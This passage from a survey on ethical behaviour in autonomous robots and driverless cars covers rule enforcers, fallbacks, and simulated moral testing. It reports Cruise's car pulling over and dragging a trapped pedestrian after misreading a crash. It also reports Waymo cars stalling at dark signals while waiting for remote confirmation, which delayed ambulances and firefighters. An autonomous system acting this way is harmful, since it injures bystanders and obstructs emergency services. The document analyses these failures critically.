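Under the first reading, the robot urges on a patient who is in pain. Under the second, it handles pain correctly, but in the last row it asks a patient who has done everything right how they want to continue. Neither reading suits the whole list, because the second exception depends on the first but the third does not. The simplest fix is probably to give pain its own rule and limit the exercise rule to patients without pain. Without that limit, both rules would apply to a patient in pain, and the robot might show the next exercise while calling the nurse.

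De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately so that the robot would respond in proportion and find out whether a patient merely lacked motivation before interrupting the session. They say the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. This division of work is reasonable, but it depends on which program makes the final decision, and in their design that is the enforcer.

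### From a sensor reading to a changed action

A patient may stop an exercise early even after the robot has encouraged them, when the robot's own planner has scheduled the next exercise. The enforcer works in a loop of four stages: monitoring, analysis, planning and execution.

The monitor collects readings through the robot's own interfaces. For example, the camera may count six repetitions when the programme called for ten. The monitor converts this into the terms of the rule: the patient is not exercising, did fewer repetitions than expected, and has already been encouraged. The monitor then starts the analysis because a condition has changed.

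The rule engine performs the next two stages together, checking all nine rules against the current conditions. In the exercise rule, the first two exceptions are true and the third is false, so the engine returns an obligation to ask the patient how to go on. The executor translates this into tasks the robot can perform, such as showing a question on its screen, and sends them to the robot's behaviour manager, the component that decides which task runs next.

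At this point, the enforcer replaces the robot's action. The behaviour manager gives the enforcer's tasks priority over anything already planned, so the question appears instead of the next exercise. The change has to wait until the robot is in a stable state, because dropping a task mid-movement could cause an accident. The robot's ordinary software still handles everything else, including movement and daily planning. Staff can also load revised rules while the robot is running.

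The same priority could cause trouble for a patient who has finished the repetitions but is in pain. If the ordinary software decided to stop the session, the enforcer might override that decision and start the next exercise, unless the designers had made an exception for such cases.

### What 750 correct answers show

Before testing the program, De Sanctis and colleagues asked four computing academics who had published on rules of this kind to review the rules. The reviewers improved the set, for example by adding a rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data when the patient has not consented. One thought the law required it, and two thought it was a matter of respecting the patient's autonomy. The researchers agreed with the legal explanation. The panel included no patients or nurses, who might have noticed different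 problems.

The researchers then generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the program chose the expected action in every case. The new action reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and within 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A patient would not notice this delay. It would matter more in a car, which travels about 1.1 metres in 76 milliseconds at 50 km/h, but it would not rule out using the system there. The rule engine took only 1.68 milliseconds on average. More than half of the delay came from the program around it, which tracks the conditions and calls the engine.

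The engine takes longer to process larger sets of rules. The researchers generated 110 artificial sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default and each exception as one clause. Processing time grew with roughly the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses about quadrupled the time. Sets with around 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds, and the care robot's nine rules have only 23 clauses.

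The researchers derived the expected answers from the program's own rules, so the perfect score is good evidence that the program follows those rules but not that the rules are right. For example, when a simulated patient was in pain and had finished every repetition, the robot passed if it moved on to the next exercise.

Such a test can reveal little about the rules themselves. In another of the nine rules, a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, and the robot is supposed to ask whether it may leave the door open. As printed, the rule's final exception makes the robot do nothing if it has not yet asked, so it would never ask. The "not" is probably a mistake, but if the program contained the same mistake, the expected answers would have contained it too, and the score would still have been 750 out of 750.

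The test also bypassed perception. A test program supplied the conditions directly, so no camera had to count repetitions and no software had to recognise pain. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which encodes parts of the UK Highway Code for driverless cars, makes the same simplification by assuming that the sensor readings are correct. In the school bus case in Austin, even a perfect rule enforcer would have let the car proceed once the remote assistant had given the wrong answer.

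De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the correct actions. That prototype did not yet implement time limits, such as the one-minute rest before the next exercise.

### Enforcing traffic law on a moving car

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) tested in a simulator whether enforcing Chinese traffic law on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, produced the right behaviour. The program sits between the planner and the controls. It calculates how close each planned path comes to breaking a law, and if the margin is too small, it changes the part of the plan where a change would increase the margin most.

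In one example, the plan would have taken the car just past the stop line as the light turned red. The program moved one planned position back by 7.7 metres and did not change the others. Each check took about 2 milliseconds on average.

Sun and colleagues chose junctions where Apollo was known to break the law, and ran each one 100 times. At one junction, Apollo obeyed the law in 40 runs without enforcement and in up to 99 with it. At a T-junction with heavy traffic, enforcement raised the figure only from 45 to at most 55. Apollo sometimes issued a stop command there, which outranks the planned path, so correcting the path had no effect in those cases. This order of priority is the opposite of the care robot's. It reduces compliance with the law somewhat, but it is the safer choice for a car.

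The margin also needed tuning. The program sometimes reacted too late when the margin was very small. With a large margin, it corrected paths that had nothing wrong with them, and the number of compliant runs at a third junction fell from 96 to 35 or fewer. So even a program that enforces fixed rules depends on a number that somebody must choose, like the safety distance in an ordinary planner.

### Finding contradictions before use

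Rules written by different people can contradict each other, often only in situations nobody anticipated. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot with two rules. If the user falls, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the user refuses, it must not call for four minutes. The second rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, which conflicts with the first if the alarm sounds just after the user refuses.

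Suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot must call by the third minute and must not call before the fourth. Every action breaks a rule, so the robot is in an ethical dilemma, but the people who wrote its rules created the dilemma and can remove it.

Software can search for such cases by translating the rules into logic and looking for a possible sequence of events after which no action satisfies all of them. When the rules have time limits, this often means finding a period when the robot must act that falls entirely within periods when it must not. In the example, this happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall.

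Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the contradiction, because the robot can always wait out the ban and still call in time. But it may have to wait up to a minute during a fire, for no good reason. An exception for fire would be better. The software can confirm that the robot has some way to obey the rules, but people still have to judge whether that way is sensible.

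In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) also look for redundant rules, which can be removed without changing anything, and for sets of rules that are too restrictive because they prevent something the system is meant to do. Suppose a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, but is also supposed to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes. The first two requirements make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot meet all three. A tool that compares rules only in pairs would miss this conflict, because any two of the requirements are compatible.

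Finally, a set of rules is insufficient if the system can obey every rule and still do something that people have listed as unacceptable. This was by far the most common fault when Feng and colleagues checked 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a forestry drone and a driverless car. They found 38 such gaps, with at least one in every project. They also found 20 contradictions, each arising only in particular situations. Each project took less than a minute to check.

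The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand, so the remaining contradictions were presumably hard for people to spot. However, the rule writers were all co-authors of the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the method's developers. The method also does not cover one class of contradiction. It found the conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm without anyone listing it, but it can find a gap only if someone has thought to list the unacceptable behaviour.

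A check made before deployment needs to be repeated when rules or preferences change. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient who withdraws consent to some tracking while a health monitor is following them outdoors. The new setting forbids tracking that the monitoring goal requires, so the controller cannot satisfy both.

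### Rules compared with weighing risks

The Munich planner and the care robot's enforcer both turn ethical judgements into a form a computer can apply quickly, the planner as weights and the enforcer as rules. Rules make a system's behaviour easier to predict. A nurse who has read the exercise rule can work out what the robot will do, while few people could predict a planner's path from its weights. But rules can also make behaviour change abruptly at a threshold. The care robot treats a room as too warm at 26 °C, so a change of a tenth of a degree can change what it does.

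Rules are also easier to audit. The Munich planner can print the cost of every path it considered, but a reader still has to judge whether a cost of 0.0095 was acceptable. A reader doesn't have to make that judgment when a log records that the robot asked the patient because it had already encouraged them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes rankings in which an ethical rule overrides a traffic law, so that a car can record which higher rule it was following when it crossed a line on the road.

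The right ranking of rules depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may have to put progress above staying on its own side of the road. Rules are also poorly suited to weighing one amount against another. A short list of exceptions cannot specify how much extra risk to an oncoming driver is worth another half metre of space for a cyclist.

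*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its planner sorts driving rules into four tiers, with safety at the top, then traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The planner may break a rule, but each violation adds a penalty equal to the tier's weight multiplied by the square of the violation. The weights differ by orders of magnitude between tiers. At every step, the planner records how far it departed from each rule.

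The ranking strongly favors higher-tier rules but doesn't guarantee that they take priority. With invented weights of 10,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, a safety violation of size 0.01 adds a penalty of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, the same as a comfort violation of size 1. Because violations are squared, small ones add very little penalty, even in the top tier. Hajieghrary and colleagues accept this because squared penalties made the calculation more reliable. The planner typically took 28 milliseconds per step, and at most 104. In 150 simulated scenarios, it did about as well on safety and traffic law overall as the recorded human drivers, but it kept to the speed limit and stayed on the drivable surface slightly less often.

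The greatest weakness of rules is that they don't cover situations nobody listed. A planner that weighs risk will produce an answer for any person it detects, even in circumstances its designers never imagined, though the answer may be poor. An enforcer does nothing unless the condition of one of its rules is met. De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's state as ethically acceptable when no rule is triggered, on the assumption that the rules are complete. If a rule is missing, the enforcer cannot distinguish a dangerous situation that no rule covers from a harmless one.

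One remedy is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested rules on an AI agent that controls a robot arm. One rule lets the arm pour water only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants, so it stops before pouring water on a laptop even if nobody thought to forbid that. Without the rules, the agent carried out 78.57% of the hazardous instructions in the worst of ten categories; with the full set, it carried out none in any category. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same hazards, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the rules would handle new ones.

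The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks that the agent completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%. This reduction seems acceptable, because without the rules the machine might start a fire. Stopping is safe for an arm holding a mug of water, but it may not be for a car on a motorway.

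## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

Designers can program a system to stop when it meets something unfamiliar, but the system must first detect that the thing is unfamiliar. Perception software tends to sort whatever it detects into the categories it was trained on, often with high confidence, so designers add separate checks for unfamiliarity. They also have to choose a fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot continue normally.

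### Checks for unfamiliar conditions

The simplest check compares the car's circumstances with its approved operating conditions. If the rain is too heavy or the road is not on the approved map, the car begins its fallback. The check is fast and easy to audit, but it covers only conditions that someone thought to measure.

Designers can also train several neural networks on different samples of data and compare their outputs. On an ordinary street, five networks might all estimate the probability that the lane ahead is clear at between 0.95 and 0.98. In front of an overturned lorry, the same networks might give 0.97, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The disagreement is a warning, even if none of the networks has learned to recognise an overturned lorry. But networks trained on similar data can have the same weaknesses and agree on a wrong estimate.

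Every such check also raises false alarms. Suppose a check catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar ones, and that one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. If the car stops at every alarm, most of its stops will block ordinary streets for no reason. A less sensitive check would cause fewer needless stops but miss more real hazards.

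### Prediction sets with a calibrated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single forecast with a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. Suppose a car forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and its designers want a circle around that point that contains the pedestrian at least 80% of the time. They test the forecasts on nine recorded pedestrians who were not in the training data. The errors, from smallest to largest, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 metres.

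With *n* recordings and an accepted error rate *α*, the radius of the circle is the *k*th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the radius is 1.2 metres.

This works because, if a tenth pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the first nine, that person's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of taking one of the first eight places, which would put it within 1.2 metres. Bad forecasts make the circle larger but don't change this probability. A 90% circle would have a radius of 2.0 metres, and a 99% circle would require at least 99 recordings.

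The rate is an average over all pedestrians, so it can hide poor coverage of a particular group. If 5% of pedestrians are running children, a 90% circle might contain 94% of the other pedestrians but only 14% of the children (0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90). Designers can calibrate a separate circle for children if they have enough recordings and the car can recognise a child.

The guarantee also weakens when a new pedestrian comes from different conditions than the recorded ones. Suppose the street lights fail, people cross in unusual places, and every error doubles. A pedestrian is now inside the 1.2-metre circle only if the error would previously have been 0.6 metres or less. Based on the ranking, the chance of that is about 5 in 10, but the software still treats the circle as 80% reliable.

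The car can detect this by counting its misses. Twenty forecasts should produce about four misses. If the forecasts are independent, ten or more would occur by chance only about once in every 400 sets of twenty. However, the car can count ten misses only after ten people have walked where the planner did not expect them.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers cannot test a large neural network in every situation, but they can prove properties of a program that only brakes in a straight line. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the car while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor determines when to switch, and it must do so while the simple controller can still bring the car to safety.

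Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and it then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 14 × 0.3 + 14² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 20.5 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can cover another 1.4 metres between checks. The simple controller must therefore take over while there are still about 22 metres of clear road ahead.

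The proof holds only if the measured distance is right and the brakes work as specified. A backup that relies on the same faulty perception as the main controller may fail along with it. The proof also doesn't show whether stopping is the right thing to do. A car can slow down, stop in its lane, pull over or ask a person, and each of these protects some people but leaves others worse off. Stopping in the lane avoids hitting anyone ahead but leaves the car in the way of traffic behind. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move again to do it.

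The industry calls the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out that the term is misleading, because the standard that defines it requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was on the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman reconstructed these events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

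| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's forecasts for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software identifies a side impact |
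| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors behind the second movement. The software did not detect where the woman was, wrongly identified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. It therefore had a suitable fallback, but the software selected another because it had interpreted the crash incorrectly.

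A much cruder check limited the harm. One wheel was spinning against the trapped woman's body, and the software detected that the car was not moving as it should. It stopped the car without identifying the cause. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

The car had earlier warnings too. Its software tracked the woman until she was hit, then lost her. Koopman argues that losing track of a pedestrian just after a nearby collision should have been enough to keep the car stopped until a remote worker had looked. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

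Cruise described the first impact with the woman as unavoidable and blamed the Nissan's hit-and-run driver for throwing her into the car's lane. That driver did start the sequence but, contrary to Cruise's description, Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. That standard is demanding because it leaves the car less than 0.8 seconds. The case against the pullover is stronger because the car had already stopped, and nothing in the published timeline required it to move again 0.05 seconds later.

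Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it protects passengers and other drivers from a second collision, but it could drag someone trapped under the car. Some invented numbers show how sure the car should be that nobody is there before it moves. Suppose that waiting in the lane for a human to check carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rear-end crash with harm 0.2, a risk of 0.0002. If dragging a trapped person would do harm of 0.9, moving is the lower risk only when the chance of someone being underneath is below 0.0002 ÷ 0.9, or about 1 in 4,500. On a motorway, where waiting might carry a 1 in 50 chance of a crash with harm 0.8, moving is the lower risk at any chance below about 1 in 56. Any fixed rule about pulling over contains a judgement like this, whether or not its designers calculated it.

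The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to disclose it by playing regulators a full video. Connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

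### Asking a remote person

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. A person can prevent a bad fallback only if the car waits for their answer before starting it.

The Waymo car that hit a girl in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. That was a better sequence than Cruise's, but Waymo says in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without this confirmation" from an agent (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo does not explain in the letter how a car makes sure no one is underneath before it moves.

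Waymo's remote agents answer questions from its cars and suggest paths, which the cars can reject. The company says its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Tesla gives its remote staff more power, allowing them to drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

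All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* also criticises transmission delays, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo replies that its cars avoid collisions themselves, without help from its agents. This is persuasive on delay, because a quarter of a second hardly matters to a car waiting at a junction. It doesn't address wrong answers from agents, such as the one that sent a car past a school bus in Austin, or what happens when too many cars request help at once.

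Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, they keep up. At 160, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after 20 minutes 400 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait nearly three minutes for an answer. Demand rose by less than a quarter, but the wait grew from seconds to minutes. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in San Francisco.

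### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask an agent to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions.

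A single dark traffic signal was within the cars' operating conditions, but having so many at once was unfamiliar, and checking each car separately would not have detected this. The stalled cars also blocked each other. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear when the software and remote staff treat each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can.

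Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

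*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the way at the substation fire, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. A third held up a crew on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted more than two and a half hours in total, and most of that time was probably spent on hold.

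The city acknowledges that its records were not designed to measure this and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. That uncertainty affects the total far more than it affects the three incidents in the fire department's dispatch records. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city counted at least four.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. They protected passengers and cross traffic from a misjudged turn, but during the power cut much of the burden fell on people waiting for an ambulance, a fire engine or a bus, who had no part in the decision. One of the city's buses or trams was stuck for 41 minutes. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, but declined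 to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The company also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules, because it had already made improvements. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that operators test with local agencies. Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. The city's case is strong, because an earthquake could combine dark traffic signals with fires, damaged roads and failed phone networks. Waymo says a car that loses contact with its agents can find a place to pull over, but after an earthquake hundreds of cars might need to do so at once, possibly along evacuation routes.

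### Obstructed emergency services

Fires and road accidents are more common than power cuts. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called in the developers to present solutions by the end of the month.

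The pattern combines two opposite failures. A car that drives into an emergency scene should have stopped sooner, but either did not recognise the scene or did not respond correctly. One that blocks an ambulance may have recognised the scene but stopped in the wrong place. If developers respond to the letter only by making cars stop more readily, they could reduce the first failure and increase the second. The cars need a fallback that accounts for who else has to use the road, such as backing up to clear a lane or following a firefighter's hand signals.

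When a driverless car is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals. If these don't work, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker or microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can move it. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

Officials in Austin said Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation. Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. This is no doubt true, but, as with school buses, the rate per encounter and the length of each delay would be more informative.

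Maxwell also reports that California has adopted rules that let police cite the operators of driverless cars. In July, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fines for cars that impede emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). The trouble continued in November, when someone in the city filmed a Waymo car trying to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic (Woodard, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, 2026).

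### Ways of adapting and what they cost

After a failure like these, a developer can change the software, narrow the operating conditions or let the system adjust itself as it runs.

After the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that it can mark a region as being without power. Cars there then cross dark junctions more decisively and ask for help less often. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. These changes address what the individual cars could not detect, but they came after the ambulance had been delayed. Cars that ask for help less often will block fewer streets, but they will occasionally make a mistake that an agent would have caught. Developers can compare the new version with the old one in simulation before releasing it, though the school bus failures began when an update to one part of the software disrupted another.

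Narrowing the operating conditions is faster, and Waymo did it on the day of the San Antonio flood. But passengers lose the service and may have no easy alternative. The method is also limited during an emergency, because cars already on the road have to go somewhere. Reports to San Francisco peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Warnings to keep out of a small area can fail too. On the night of the power cut, the city sent "avoid the area" messages about the second fire at 5.32 and 5.37 p.m., and at 5.43 dispatchers were calling Waymo about a car fully blocking a nearby street.

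A system that learns during operation could respond without waiting for its developer. For example, the car could widen the circle around the pedestrian by 8 centimetres after every miss and narrow it by 2 centimetres after every success. These changes balance when one forecast in five is a miss, so in steady conditions the success rate would settle near its 80% target even if the original recordings no longer applied.

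In the example where the errors double, the radius would take well over 40 forecasts to grow from 1.2 metres to 2.4. It grows by an average of 3 centimetres per forecast at first, when half the forecasts miss, and then more slowly as misses become rarer. A larger step would speed this up but make the radius jump after each miss.

The cars also become less predictable. Two cars from the same fleet could reach the same crossing with different circles because one had spent the morning on quiet streets and the other outside a school. The car from the quiet streets might pass closer to a child, although both ran the software the regulator had approved. To reconstruct its decision, an investigator would need that morning's record of hits and misses as well as the software.

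## How a simulated test of ethical behaviour is built and scored

When a developer changes a system after a failure, someone has to test the new version before it operates around the public again. Testers usually use a simulator because, as *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) points out, physical tests are slow, costly and legally restricted. They also have to decide what counts as good behaviour, which is harder than running the software.

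### The parts of a test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a car will wait for a school bus. The scenario describes a two-lane road, a stopped bus with its stop arm out, four children getting off, and the car approaching at 25 mph with a city bus behind it. The simulator computes how everyone moves and what the car's sensors would detect. The system under test is the driving software, which receives this simulated input and returns steering and braking commands. A log records positions, speeds and detections several times a second. The test oracle is the procedure for deciding from the log whether the system behaved correctly. Here it could be a single rule that the car must not pass the bus while the stop arm is out.

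That line is too simple, because a car that never moves again because its software has crashed also passes. The tester could add that the car must set off within ten seconds of the arm folding away.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a verdict can go wrong. In a false rejection, the system fails a scenario it could not have passed. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that needs 15 metres to stop, and there is nowhere to steer, every car fails and the tester learns nothing about any of them. In a false acceptance, the system passes without having to do anything. A car that meets a green light can drive through at a constant speed, and the log looks the same whether the software checked the light or ignored it. Li and colleagues conclude that a good scenario can be passed, but only if the car visibly changes what it was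 doing.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Traffic law specifies what a car should do at a school bus, but not whether a car that cannot stop should stay in its lane and hit three people or swerve and hit one. To score the second case, a tester has to get the right answer from somewhere else. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, and it also affects ordinary software. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) notes that testers struggle to choose a measure of fairness because the relevant one depends on what the software is for.

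The choice of oracle can greatly change a score. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a collision and the car must keep straight, swerve left or swerve right. The oracle they call utilitarian accepts only the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. The other, a rather crude version of Kant's ethics, accepts only keeping straight. Since keeping straight injures the fewest pedestrians in 60 of the 200 scenarios, a car that never swerves would score 30% with the first oracle and 100% with the second.

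Mbrice and colleagues then trained a program on a third standard, the preferences of two people who had never studied ethical theory and who picked the more ethical drive from pairs of simulated drives. The program matched the fewest-casualties oracle in 17 of the 40 scenarios kept back for testing (42.5%). Always swerving left would match that oracle in half of the full set. In about half of the scenarios, the program chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties, a choice the raters had tended to favour.

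So whether 42.5% is a bad result depends on whose standard we accept. As Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that people in general favour self-sacrifice, because there were only two raters. It also doesn't show that the program learned the raters' preferences well, since a program that had learned them badly could get the same score.

A bigger survey would make the standard more representative, but that wouldn't make it right. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to scoring programs against the Moral Machine data. An image-recognition benchmark compares a program's answer with what is in the photograph, whereas a benchmark built from the game compares it with the players' average opinion. A high score therefore shows that the program agrees with the players, and LaCroix argues that it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of how ethically the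 program behaves.

### Comparing one run with another

Testers of mathematical software get around a milder version of the problem with metamorphic testing. They change the input in a known way and check how the output changes, without needing the right answer for either input. For example, someone checking a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*). If the program gives different answers for the two, it has a bug.

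Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply the idea to collisions that a car cannot avoid. They start with a scenario, alter one attribute of the people in it, run both versions and check whether the results satisfy a relation. They propose four relations:

1. Equal treatment. If two scenarios *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ only in a protected trait, such as age, gender or skin tone, the car must drive identically in both: π(*s*₁) = π(*s*₂), where π is the recorded drive.
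2. People before animals. If a person and an animal are both in the way, the car must be less likely to hit the person: P(person) < P(animal).
3. Fewest casualties. If one lane holds *l*₁ people and the other holds more, the number of casualties must not exceed *l*₁.
4. Regard for traffic rules. If the pedestrians in lane 1 are breaking the rules and those in lane 2 are keeping them, the car must be more likely to hit someone in lane 1: P₁ > P₂.

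Only the first relation compares two runs. The third can be checked on a single run, while the second and fourth need many runs to estimate the probabilities. These three are ordinary oracles, because each specifies whom the car should spare.

Read literally, the second and fourth relations also fail a car that hits nobody, because its chance of hitting either party is zero, and zero isn't less than zero. The third would wrongly pass a car that could have stopped but ran over the one person in the emptier lane. Tang and colleagues intend the relations only for unavoidable collisions, where neither problem arises, so the tester has to make sure that the collision is unavoidable.

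The first relation is too strict in a different way. A car that began to slow earlier for a child than for an adult would fail it. Most parents would want the car to do this, and the German rule behind the relation doesn't forbid extra care before an accident becomes unavoidable.

Comparing runs also assumes that the software is consistent. If a car swerved left or right at random, two runs with identical pedestrians would end differently half the time, and a tester who ran each version of the scenario once could mistake this for prejudice. Li and colleagues found a related inconsistency in most of the eight openly available driving programs they tested. After completing a manoeuvre, these programs could fail to complete it when the test restarted from a point partway through. A tester therefore needs to run each version many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

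### A child, an adult and a boar

Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driver built into VTD, a commercial driving simulator. In one scenario, a woman stood on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl stood in the lane to the left. The car started at 100 km/h so that it could not stop in time. It tended to spare the woman and hit the girl. In another scenario, with a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, the car hit the pedestrian. Tang and colleagues describe both outcomes as moral issues in the software's decisions.

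The positions alone might explain the first result. The woman was straight ahead, so a car that steers left around whatever is in front of it would hit the girl. Swapping the woman and the girl, as the first relation requires, would test this explanation. If the car still steers left and now hits the woman, it has taken the same path in both drives and passes. Tang and colleagues report the trend but give no results for the swapped arrangement.

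If the car hit the girl in both arrangements, it would be treating the two people differently, but the cause might be its perception. Tang and colleagues cite research in which detection software missed children at a rate 20.14% higher than for adults. At 100 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so detecting a smaller body slightly later leaves less room to steer away from it. To check whether the cause is perception or planning, the tester can rerun the scenario with the simulator supplying everyone's true position and type.

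| Whom the car hits after the swap | Result with perfect detection | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Not needed | Position |
| The girl | The car no longer favours the woman | Perception |
| The girl | The car still favours the woman | Priorities in the planner |

Only the last row would be evidence about values, and it is the least likely explanation here because nothing in the paper suggests that this driver estimates a pedestrian's age or can tell a boar from other obstacles. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, doubt that cars could detect personal details at all. This mismatch between what the scenarios assume and what a car can perceive goes back to the Moral Machine, where, as *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out, the car recognised every character with complete certainty.

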